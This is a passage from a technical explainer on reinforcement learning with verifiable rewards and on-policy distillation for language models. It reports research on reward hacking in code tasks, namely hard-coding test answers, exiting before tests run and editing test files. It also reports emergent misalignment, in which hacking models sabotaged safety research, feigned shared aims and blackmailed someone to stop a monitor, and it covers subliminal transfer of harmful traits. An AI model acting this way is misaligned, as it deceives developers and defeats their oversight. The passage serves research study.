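Here $\rho_i$ is the response's current probability divided by its probability at sampling, and the clip is the same limit on updates that PPO uses. Many implementations compute the ratio for each token separately. The clip then restricts increases in probability more for rare tokens than for common ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that started at a probability of 0.01 has no incentive to rise past 0.012. For a token that started at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so it never applies. *DAPO* raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 to give rare tokens more room to increase.

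### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known early demonstration of RLVR is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI described in 2025. The developers applied GRPO to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without an SFT stage first, because they suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could find. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted terms, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between designated tags, and it did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

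Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 percent. Responses grew longer throughout training, and the model began to recheck its reasoning and try alternatives. At step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

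The model was still a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions, which the reward had not covered. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developers first trained the model on several thousand conversational examples and later added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, so training on the checker's reward alone had produced a policy that scored slightly higher but that readers liked less.

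DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that training on a correctness signal alone can produce a large gain, at least when the pretrained model is strong. Pass@k helps to determine whether such training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

### Long responses and prompt difficulty

A single score per response is less informative when responses run to tens of thousands of tokens, and length limits add another problem. A response cut off at the limit has no final answer, so the checker marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound. When *DAPO* left such responses out of the update, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30 to 36 percent.

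Prompts also need to be the right difficulty. If a policy solves a problem 1 percent of the time, a group of 16 responses contains at least one success only about 15 percent of the time, and the other groups are wasted. Just as many groups are wasted on a problem that the policy solves 99 percent of the time. At a 20 percent success rate, 97 percent of groups contain both outcomes. The right set of prompts changes as the policy improves, because more groups become entirely correct.

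*DAPO* deals with this by discarding uniform groups and sampling more prompts until the batch is full. The developers added this change last, and it raised accuracy from 42 to 50 percent. The extra sampling uses more compute, but the run reached a given accuracy sooner. Filtering can't help with a problem that the policy never solves.

### Checkers that give the wrong verdict

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors. Programs that compare mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, such as "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". In one study they review, at least 99 percent of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but the programs accepted only 86 to 93 percent of all correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35 to 58 percent of correct answers. Acceptance also depends heavily on settings, with four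 configurations of common mathematics checkers accepting between 54 and 95 percent of the same set of equivalent answers.

Test suites often accept incorrect programs, because a few tests cannot cover everything a program should do. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, and asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bugs. On 22 percent of the tasks, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. With a stronger model writing the patches, the figure was 58 percent. Not every difference is a fault, and the stronger model's patches differed from the reference fix on an input described in the bug report for only 22 percent of tasks.

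Rajan also checked 873 solutions from a dataset used to train an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. AI reviewers judged 6.9 percent of them to be wrong fixes. No person labelled the cases, and a second AI reviewer gave a higher figure. Tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that the tests for at least 59 percent of them rejected correct solutions.

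If the errors are random, their effect is easy to work out. Let the checker accept a share $a$ of wrong responses and reject a share $b$ of correct ones. A wrong response then earns $a$ on average and a correct one earns $1-b$, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to

$$1 - a - b$$

A checker that accepts 5 percent of wrong responses and rejects 10 percent of correct ones keeps 85 percent of the signal, which is the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong responses. If the gap is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if it is negative, wrong answers earn higher rewards on average. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also rescales the update but doesn't change its direction.

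Policies can learn from surprisingly noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, leaving a gap of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, still reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9 percent without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, collapsed when 30 percent were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

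Errors that follow a pattern can be far more damaging, even if they are rare at first. In another experiment, researchers rigged an arithmetic checker to accept any response containing a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", final accuracy was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a sound checker. When the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of the response, accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent. The policy did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the policy produced the trigger at the start of training and how much reward the trigger earned. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the result, because GRPO can increase the frequency of mistakes that the checker accepts.

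### Gains from random rewards

Some policies improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was about 49 percent before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
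|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

Spurious rewards rarely helped the Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the alternatives changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

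Shao and colleagues looked for a useful behavior that Qwen already had and that training made more frequent. They found that Qwen often wrote Python code while reasoning, although it could not run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time when they included code and 28.0 percent of the time when they did not. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65 percent to about 90 percent or more.

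Rewards assigned by coin toss shouldn't favour any behaviour, since their upward and downward pushes should cancel on average. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of these rewards to GRPO's clipping. The upper limit holds back rare tokens but not common ones, so training can strengthen what the model already tends to do, which in Qwen's case happened to be useful.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue instead that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 percent of problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released later, Qwen reproduced none. They then generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the training. Correct rewards improved accuracy steadily, random rewards made training unstable with no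 reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

The evidence of memorisation is strong. The arithmetic test is less conclusive, because long calculations may not benefit from the habits that help on competition problems. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. They derive a bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too weak to teach the model anything directly, though clipping does make the policy less varied. They also report that random rewards improved Llama models and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen developers. Contamination of Qwen-Math cannot explain those gains.

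More recent work has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory account and hypothesizes that such training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Because the prompts contained no real problem to remember, this difference suggests that a prompt can draw out an existing skill, which random updates can then strengthen.

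Part of the measured gain from reinforcement learning comes from a low starting point. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's chat format, which the pretrained model had not learned to use, sharply lowered the model's accuracy. Much of the apparent improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B only restored the accuracy it had without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat showing the original model a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

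The dispute affects more than random rewards, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy used a Qwen model. When a new RLVR method improves Qwen on an old benchmark, the reward may have contributed little to the gain. Evaluating the method therefore requires a random-reward baseline, a second model family and problems newer than the models.

### Passing tests without solving the task

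A model can reward-hack a test suite in a few general ways. It can write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Rajan's training data included a patch that did this by matching the tests' random numbers and looking up the answers in a table. The model can also write a program that stops before the tests have run, in a way that the grading software counts as success. If it has access to the test files, it can change them.

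The measured reward keeps rising when a model cheats, so the training curve looks healthy. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked true success separately. True success levelled off in two models when cheating began and fell in two others.

Training can strengthen a hack only after the policy finds it, and examples of hacks make finding one easier. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, two of eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. When the researchers first trained six models on solutions of which only 1.2 percent contained a hack, two of the six were hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true success collapsed. Wrong fixes in a dataset like the one Rajan audited could therefore matter more than their small share suggests.

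### Effects on wider behaviour

Learning to cheat on tests can change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported an experiment with coding environments that models could exploit. Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs* that the models that learned to exploit them also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims, although the training had rewarded none of this. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior from narrow training emergent misalignment.

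The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the system prompt during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but it does not develop the wider misbehaviour. This is likely because pretraining text links cheating with bad character, and the prompt breaks that link by permitting the hack.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect. The system prompt contained hints about the available hacks, so the experiment did not measure how often a model would find them unaided. Only the runs that learned to hack became more misaligned, for example by blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system in a simulated office. With inoculation prompts, the hacking models scored about the same as models that never hacked.

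Putting the same message into earlier training did not work. The researchers trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favorably, but once it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so its effect may depend on the model or the environment.

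Inoculation may also hide some of the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models by SFT on bad examples with inoculation prompts. The models behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the models trained on their own text or on examples with reasoning, both of which are closer to RLVR. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in RLVR for production models. Anthropic reports in a post that longer training sometimes weakens the method. Where possible, removing the flaws in the tests avoids these uncertainties. In Jose and Stastny's control runs, models trained on a repaired environment did not become more misaligned.

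### The dropped KL penalty and the claim that checks cannot be gamed

One reason to drop the KL penalty is that a program that checks the final answer, unlike a reward model, stays accurate when the style of the response changes. *DAPO* adds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, which the penalty would restrict. Dropping the penalty also saves the compute needed to run a reference model.

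In *Q&A 3*, Lambert agrees with this reasoning and adds that training on mathematics in the RLVR stage of the open model Tülu 3 did not damage other skills. DeepSeek-AI kept a penalty, but set $\beta = 0.001$ and replaced the reference model every 400 steps. By the formula for the optimal policy, a reward of 1 then multiplies a response's odds relative to one with no reward by $e^{1000}$, so the penalty did little more than slow the model's change.

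The penalty can even hurt when the checker makes random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an analysis in which a policy trained without the penalty eventually recovers from such errors, while one trained with it settles at a lower accuracy. But the case for dropping the penalty assumes that the checker accepts the right responses. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective stops the policy from learning wrong responses that the checker accepts.

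Several researchers have treated automatic checks as impossible or very hard to game, and for short mathematical answers this is close to true. In one test on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The policy had to produce the right answer to earn the reward, although it could still do so through bad reasoning.

An automatic check is an unreliable reward when it tests something easier than the task. On a logic benchmark, the task was to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether the model labelled the given examples correctly. On up to 74 percent of the hard problems, one model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) listed the labels instead of finding a rule. Similarly, Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the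 statement expresses the intended problem.

Developers can narrow these gaps. On one set of tasks involving software tools, stricter graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering the rate of real success. But good tests are hard to write. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, 62 percent of the new tests rejected the reference fix, so each one had to run against a known correct solution before it could serve as a reward.

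## Learning from a teacher model

A teacher model gives a training signal on every token, even for tasks that no program can check. Distillation therefore needs no test suite, but its results depend heavily on how well the teacher suits the student.

### Training on the teacher's text

The simplest form of off-policy distillation is SFT on the teacher's responses, which needs only the teacher's text. A richer form also uses the teacher's probabilities. At each position in the teacher's text, the student minimises the forward KL between the teacher's next-token distribution and its own. If the teacher gives "75" a probability of 0.7 and "$75" a probability of 0.3, one SFT example contains only one of the two, while the probabilities show both. As Thinking Machines points out, both forms train the student to match the teacher's distribution, because sampled text is an unbiased estimate of it.

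Training on a teacher's responses improves a model quickly at first and then more slowly. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on a stronger reasoning model's responses to 400,000 prompts, and the trained model scored 60 percent on AIME 2024. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the company estimates that reaching 70 percent would take about 2 million prompts.

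The main weakness remains that the student gets no practice recovering from its own errors. Thinking Machines also cites earlier research in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its factual accuracy.

### On-policy distillation step by step

Each update in OPD has four steps:

1. The student writes a response, and the training code stores the log-probability of each token.
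2. The teacher reads the response in a single pass and computes the log-probability that it would have given to each of those tokens.
3. The difference between the two becomes the token's advantage.
4. The policy gradient updates the student with these advantages.

With $\pi_{\text{te}}$ for the teacher, the advantage of the token at position $t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{te}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

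The −3.9 for "cancel" in the shop question is such an advantage. If the student writes "$60" in another response with a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is $\ln(0.6/0.5) \approx +0.18$, a small reward. Averaged over the tokens the student might write at a position, the advantage equals minus the reverse KL, so the update lowers the reverse KL. When the two models give identical probabilities, every advantage is zero and training stops.

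In this common version, a token's advantage doesn't include its effect on the rest of the response. Thinking Machines tried counting the later tokens and saw no improvement. Judging each token separately also lets the student train on unfinished responses. Starting from the model that had reached 60 percent, on-policy distillation reached 70 percent in about 150 steps, with much less compute than reinforcement learning.

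### One token, several tokens or the whole vocabulary

The advantage above uses only the token the student sampled. Two other versions of OPD compare more of the student's and teacher's distributions at each position.

| Version | Tokens compared at each position | Strength | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | The one that the student wrote | Cheapest, and correct on average | Noisy |
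| Top-k | The student's $k$ most likely tokens, often 16 | Steadier | Leaves out the rest, which introduces a bias |
| Full vocabulary | All of them | Exact | Needs far more memory |

For a response of 7,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, the full version compares about a billion pairs of probabilities, while the top-16 version compares 112,000. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) describes top-k as a practical middle ground. The method in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) groups the remaining tokens into a single bucket so that their combined probability still counts. It gains little from raising $k$ beyond a moderate value. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) warns that noise in the sampled-token version can make the student's output less varied.

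The versions differ little in accuracy. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared the sampled-token version with top-k for $k$ of 1, 4, 16 and 64, and only $k=1$ was clearly worse. Top-1 always scores the student's most likely token, and a small update can change which token that is, which makes the signal unstable. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), top-16 and the full vocabulary gave very similar results.

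All three versions are slow to teach the student a token it almost never writes. Suppose only three words can follow "The two changes". A model computes each word's probability from a score called a logit. The last two columns show how strongly each kind of KL pushes that logit up or down.

| Next word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Push from reverse KL | Push from forward KL |
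|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cancel" | 0.50 | 0.01 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| "are" | 0.49 | 0.59 | +0.99 | +0.10 |
| "apply" | 0.01 | 0.40 | +0.06 | +0.39 |

The forward push is the teacher's probability minus the student's. The reverse push is

$$\pi_\theta(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{te}}(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{te}})\right]$$

for each word $v$. Because the student's own probability multiplies the bracket, "apply" gets almost no help, although the teacher would write it 40 percent of the time. Reverse KL corrects the mistake, but mostly by favouring the alternative that the student already used.

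Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, trace many failures of on-policy distillation (OPD) to positions where the student gives too little probability to the teacher's likely tokens. They apply forward KL at those positions. Compared with sampled-token OPD, this raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and by 2.9 to 3.4 points in programming.

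Tokens also interfere with one another because every position uses the same parameters. When Zhang and colleagues updated a model on a single position, the token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its advantage, compared with only about half the time in normal training. In one batch, a single end-of-text token had an advantage of −22.5 and accounted for nearly a third of the influence that positions had on each other.

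### Whether the student's own text helps

The usual argument for on-policy distillation is that the student learns from its own mistakes, but a typical comparison with off-policy distillation also switches from forward to reverse KL. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the source of the training text and the direction of the KL separately. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into a 1-billion-parameter model on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, using full-vocabulary KL throughout.

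The source of the text made little difference to the best average accuracy, which was 72 percent with the student's text and 73 percent with the teacher's. Forward KL gave 71 to 73 percent in every setting. Reverse KL was much more sensitive to the learning rate and ranged from 35 to 72 percent. The loss of other skills also depended mainly on the learning rate in these experiments, although researchers have credited on-policy training with preserving those skills. Average scores on unrelated tests moved by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one.

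Training on its own text did help the student when the test was harder than the training tasks. In the arithmetic task, the model combines three given numbers to reach a target. On a version with four numbers, students trained on their own text scored 10 to 15 percent higher under both kinds of KL. This advantage did not reliably last through further training with RLVR, where some students distilled on the teacher's text started near zero and finished highest.

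The teachers' responses in these main experiments averaged only about 100 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to compound. Piskorz and colleagues also tested mathematics problems with responses of about 600 tokens, where OPD with reverse KL performed best, though they ran each condition only once. OPD also did better in a larger experiment on competition mathematics in *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which distilled a model with 30 billion parameters into one with 4 billion. SFT on the teacher's text raised the student's average score from 15.4 to 35.1 percent, while OPD raised it to 42.6 percent. The two methods differed in the kind of KL as well as the text, so the result supports OPD as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of using the student's text.

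### When a stronger teacher fails

A teacher that scores higher than the student can still teach it almost nothing. Li and colleagues found this with R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek-AI had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They tried two teachers with similar scores in mathematics. Training with JustRL-1.5B, the student after additional reinforcement learning, closed more than 80 percent of the gap between student and teacher. Training with R1-Distill-7B, a larger model from the same family with slightly higher scores, produced no improvement.

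Zhao and colleagues ran the same pairs and several others for 200 steps. Their results in mathematics were less extreme but followed the same pattern.

| Student | Teacher | What the teacher is | Gain in points | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | The student after more reinforcement learning | 12.0 | 71% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-7B | A larger relative after more reinforcement learning | 6.3 | 20% |
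| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | A larger relative | 2.8 | 16% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | A larger relative after more reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | A larger relative | 2.1 | 14% |

Li and colleagues propose two conditions for successful distillation, one of which is that the teacher must have something new to teach the student. R1-Distill-7B was trained much like the smaller model in its family, so its higher score may only reflect a closer fit to the same data. In both model families, the larger model became a better teacher after further reinforcement learning.

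The other condition is that teacher and student reason in compatible ways. Li and colleagues measured compatibility as the share of the 16 most likely tokens that the two models had in common at each position. They then distilled each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers into a pretrained Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. The teachers had similar scores, but one had been trained with GRPO directly from a pretrained model, so its text was closer to the student's. The student became more accurate with that teacher. With the other teacher, the overlap eventually caught up, but the student's accuracy did not.

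A teacher's score is a poor guide to how distillation will affect the student. In a reversed experiment, Li and colleagues distilled JustRL-1.5B from R1-Distill-1.5B, its own version from before reinforcement learning, and the student lost everything that reinforcement learning had added. When they instead used R1-Distill-7B, which scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, the student fell to about the same level along nearly the same path. On-policy distillation (OPD) moves the student towards the teacher's way of writing, whether or not that improves the student's answers.

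In the successful run, the overlap between the two top-16 lists rose from about 72 to more than 91 percent. The shared tokens held 97 to 99 percent of the probability, and training on them alone worked about as well as training on all 16. In the failed run, the overlap stayed flat.

The failed teacher still gave a sensible overall signal. When Li and colleagues averaged the token advantages over whole responses, a correct response outscored a wrong one 75 percent of the time with R1-Distill-7B and 73 percent with JustRL-1.5B. They suspect that the larger model's token signals conflict and cancel out. They did not test this directly, but the interference that Zhang and colleagues measured makes it plausible. Zhao and colleagues saw the gradient shrink early with the larger teachers, while more than 60 percent of the loss remained, but could not establish why.

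OPD that would otherwise fail can sometimes succeed if the student first trains on the teacher's text. Li and colleagues trained their pretrained Qwen3 student on 200,000 responses from Qwen3-4B, then continued with OPD. Training was steadier and final accuracy clearly higher than with OPD alone. Some of that gain may come from the extra data, which the comparison run did not get. Zhang and colleagues' results also favour starting with SFT.

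Zhao and colleagues could not reproduce Li and colleagues' gain from running SFT before distillation in two other settings. With R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, accuracy was 40.2 percent with SFT first and 42.7 percent without it. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy was 22.6 percent with SFT first and 22.7 percent without it. Their students had already gone through post-training similar to their teachers', whereas Li and colleagues started from a pretrained model. SFT may therefore help when the student's writing style hinders distillation, but not when the student has little left to learn from the teacher.

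The prompts matter too. Li and colleagues improved results just by changing the wording around each problem to match the wording used in the teacher's training. Using problems the teacher had trained on also helped but made the student's output less varied, so they suggest mixing in other prompts.

### Long responses and spoiled text

The teacher's signal gets worse as a response gets longer. Li and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B with six limits on response length, from 500 to 15,000 tokens. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 worked best. With 10,000 or more, training became unstable late in the run. At the 15,000 limit, the student's output became erratic first at the ends of responses, then progressively closer to the beginning.

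To find out why, they had the teacher finish responses that the student had started. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points above the student's after 1,000 tokens of student text, but only 2 points above after 16,000. If the teacher can't reach a correct answer from a partial response, its feedback on the response's remaining tokens is unlikely to be useful.

Low KL can be a bad sign, because once a student has begun to repeat itself, more repetition is also the teacher's most probable continuation. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's text, but that text can be repetitive. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (Xin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60 percent of responses contained long stretches of low KL, and that the tokens in and after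 those stretches contributed little to what the student learned. Stopping each response when KL stayed low cut the average length from 1,480 to 596 tokens. Average accuracy rose only from 30.3 to 31.1 percent, so the method mostly saves compute.

Even in a sound response, much of the teacher's signal has nothing to do with correctness. The teacher may prefer "four" where the student wrote "4", and OPD treats that difference like any other. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the signal is useful. For each question, the researchers sampled tens of thousands of continuations to estimate the student's chance of success after each possible next token. They used these estimates to find the update that would raise accuracy fastest at that position, then measured how closely the teacher's update matched its direction, on a scale from −1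 to 1.

On a reading test, the average for a 1.7-billion-parameter student was 0.058 in responses that ended in a wrong answer and 0.001 in correct ones. The teacher's guidance therefore helped mainly when the student answered wrongly, and even then only weakly. The best teacher varied with the student and the task.

### Whether the teacher is a ceiling

A student that matches its teacher exactly can do no better than the teacher. Yang and colleagues showed how to aim past it by rewriting OPD in terms of the KL-penalized objective that RLHF uses. Adding and subtracting the log-probability of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ splits the advantage into two parts:

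$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{te}}}{\pi_\theta} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{te}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

The left part on the right-hand side acts as a reward, and the part after the minus sign is the KL penalty with $\beta = 1$. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor $\lambda$. By the formula for the optimal policy, the target then becomes

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{te}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\lambda}$$

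With $\lambda = 1$, the target is the teacher. With $\lambda$ above 1, called reward extrapolation, the student continues past the teacher in the direction that leads from the reference model to the teacher. Suppose a question has one correct and one wrong answer, and the reference model is right 50 percent of the time and the teacher 80 percent. The target is then right 85 percent of the time with $\lambda = 1.25$ and 89 percent with $\lambda = 1.5$. Any bad habit that is stronger in the teacher than in the reference model grows in the same way.

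The method also worked when the teacher was a copy of the student trained further with reinforcement learning. On four mathematics contests, the teacher averaged 46.0 percent, a student trained with ordinary OPD 46.5 percent, and a student trained with $\lambda = 1.25$ 48.0 percent. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher to only 46.9 percent, so the student's lead was not simply due to an undertrained teacher. With $\lambda = 1.5$, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, with the student learning to favor tokens whose ratio is large by accident. Responses also grew longer as $\lambda$ rose.

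Even with extrapolation, students scored below a larger teacher, a 30-billion-parameter model that averaged 59.7 percent. Extrapolation raised its 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6 to 45.3 percent and its 1.7-billion-parameter student from 23.1 to 25.4 percent. In a separate experiment, results improved further when the reference model was the teacher's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, but few outside developers have access to such a checkpoint.

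### Self-distillation

A model can also serve as its own teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, the student receives only the problem, while a frozen copy of the same model receives the problem and a worked solution. The copy scores the student's tokens as in ordinary on-policy distillation. The method doesn't need a stronger model, and the solution should help the copy score the tokens more accurately.

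On-policy self-distillation can harm models that reason at length before answering. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied it to five such models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families and tested them on three mathematics contests. All five got worse, with Qwen3-1.7B falling from 37.2 to 30.8 percent, Qwen3-8B from 63.5 to 57.8 percent, and OLMo-7B-Think, the least affected, from 61.2 to 60.4 percent.

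Showing the teacher a worked solution seems to cause much of the loss in accuracy. When Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with ordinary on-policy distillation (OPD) from Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose to 39.2 percent. When they showed Qwen3-8B the solution, accuracy dropped to 35.0 percent. Showing it only the final answer did less harm.

A teacher model that is given the solution doesn't need to reconsider its steps, so it assigns low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe" that mark a change of course. In one response that reached the correct answer, the word "but" marking a self-correction had an advantage of −12.7. Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 3.79 times per thousand tokens after ordinary on-policy distillation, about as often as before, but only 2.54 times after training with a teacher that had been given the solution. Performance fell mainly when the models could write more than 30,000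 tokens. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. Kaur and colleagues present the suppressed hesitation as a likely but unproven explanation for the losses.

Other studies report gains from self-distillation, but showing the teacher the solution may not be what produces them. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long reasoning stage. The largest lasting gains came when a teacher in reasoning mode scored a student that answered without reasoning. The student did as well or better when the teacher had not seen the solution. It scored 15.2 points higher than with an informed teacher at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 points higher at 8 billion, while the difference for the smallest model was within the margin of error. The student was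 mostly learning to do without the reasoning stage what the same model could already do with it.

Qiu and Agarwal also tested what the teacher could do with the solution. Seeing the solution raised the models' accuracy to between 41 and 64 percent on problems they almost never solved alone. But when they had to judge whether a partial solution was correct so far, they identified only 13 to 26 percent of the faulty ones. So a teacher can reach the right answer by following the solution without recognising where the student went wrong.

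### What else passes to the student

A student model can acquire habits that the developers never meant to teach. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish and used it to train students that normally wrote in English. Almost all of them switched to Spanish, except those trained on their own text with reverse KL. The teacher probably still gave a high probability to English continuations of English text, so training barely penalized these students for staying in English.

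A teacher model can pass some traits to a student through text that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on only the numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Students of a teacher that had learned harmful behaviour also began to give harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations.

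The effect generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer between unrelated models. They also proved that if two models share their starting parameters, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Readers cannot find a message in the numbers, so filtering the text for content offers little protection. Using a teacher from a different family would help, but the most effective teachers for OPD in the experiments above were versions of the student itself. Cloud and colleagues studied SFT on the teacher's text, so their results do not show how large the risk is in OPD.

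### Access to a teacher

Supervised fine-tuning requires only the teacher's text, which anyone can collect from a commercial model, but on-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student wrote. Commercial services often return only text, or probabilities for a few likely tokens in their own output, so developers usually run on-policy distillation with teachers whose weights they have.

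Comparing probabilities token by token also requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary. If the student writes "cancel" as one token and the teacher splits it into "can" and "cel", the teacher has no single probability to compare at that position. Piskorz and colleagues took each teacher and student from the same family for this reason. Methods exist for distilling across families and for on-policy training with only the teacher's text, but they are more complicated.

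The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models, but DeepSeek-AI released DeepSeek-R1 under a licence that allows distillation. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was continuing to distil American models. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

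## Subjective and partly checkable tasks

Most requests to an assistant fall between a contest problem, which has one right answer, and a short story, which has none. For example, a doctor can list the facts that a reply to a patient should contain, but a program cannot reliably find them because each fact can be worded in many ways. The choice of reward therefore depends on how much of a response's quality developers can specify in advance.

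### From exact answers to taste

| What decides quality | Examples | Usual reward | What the reward can miss |
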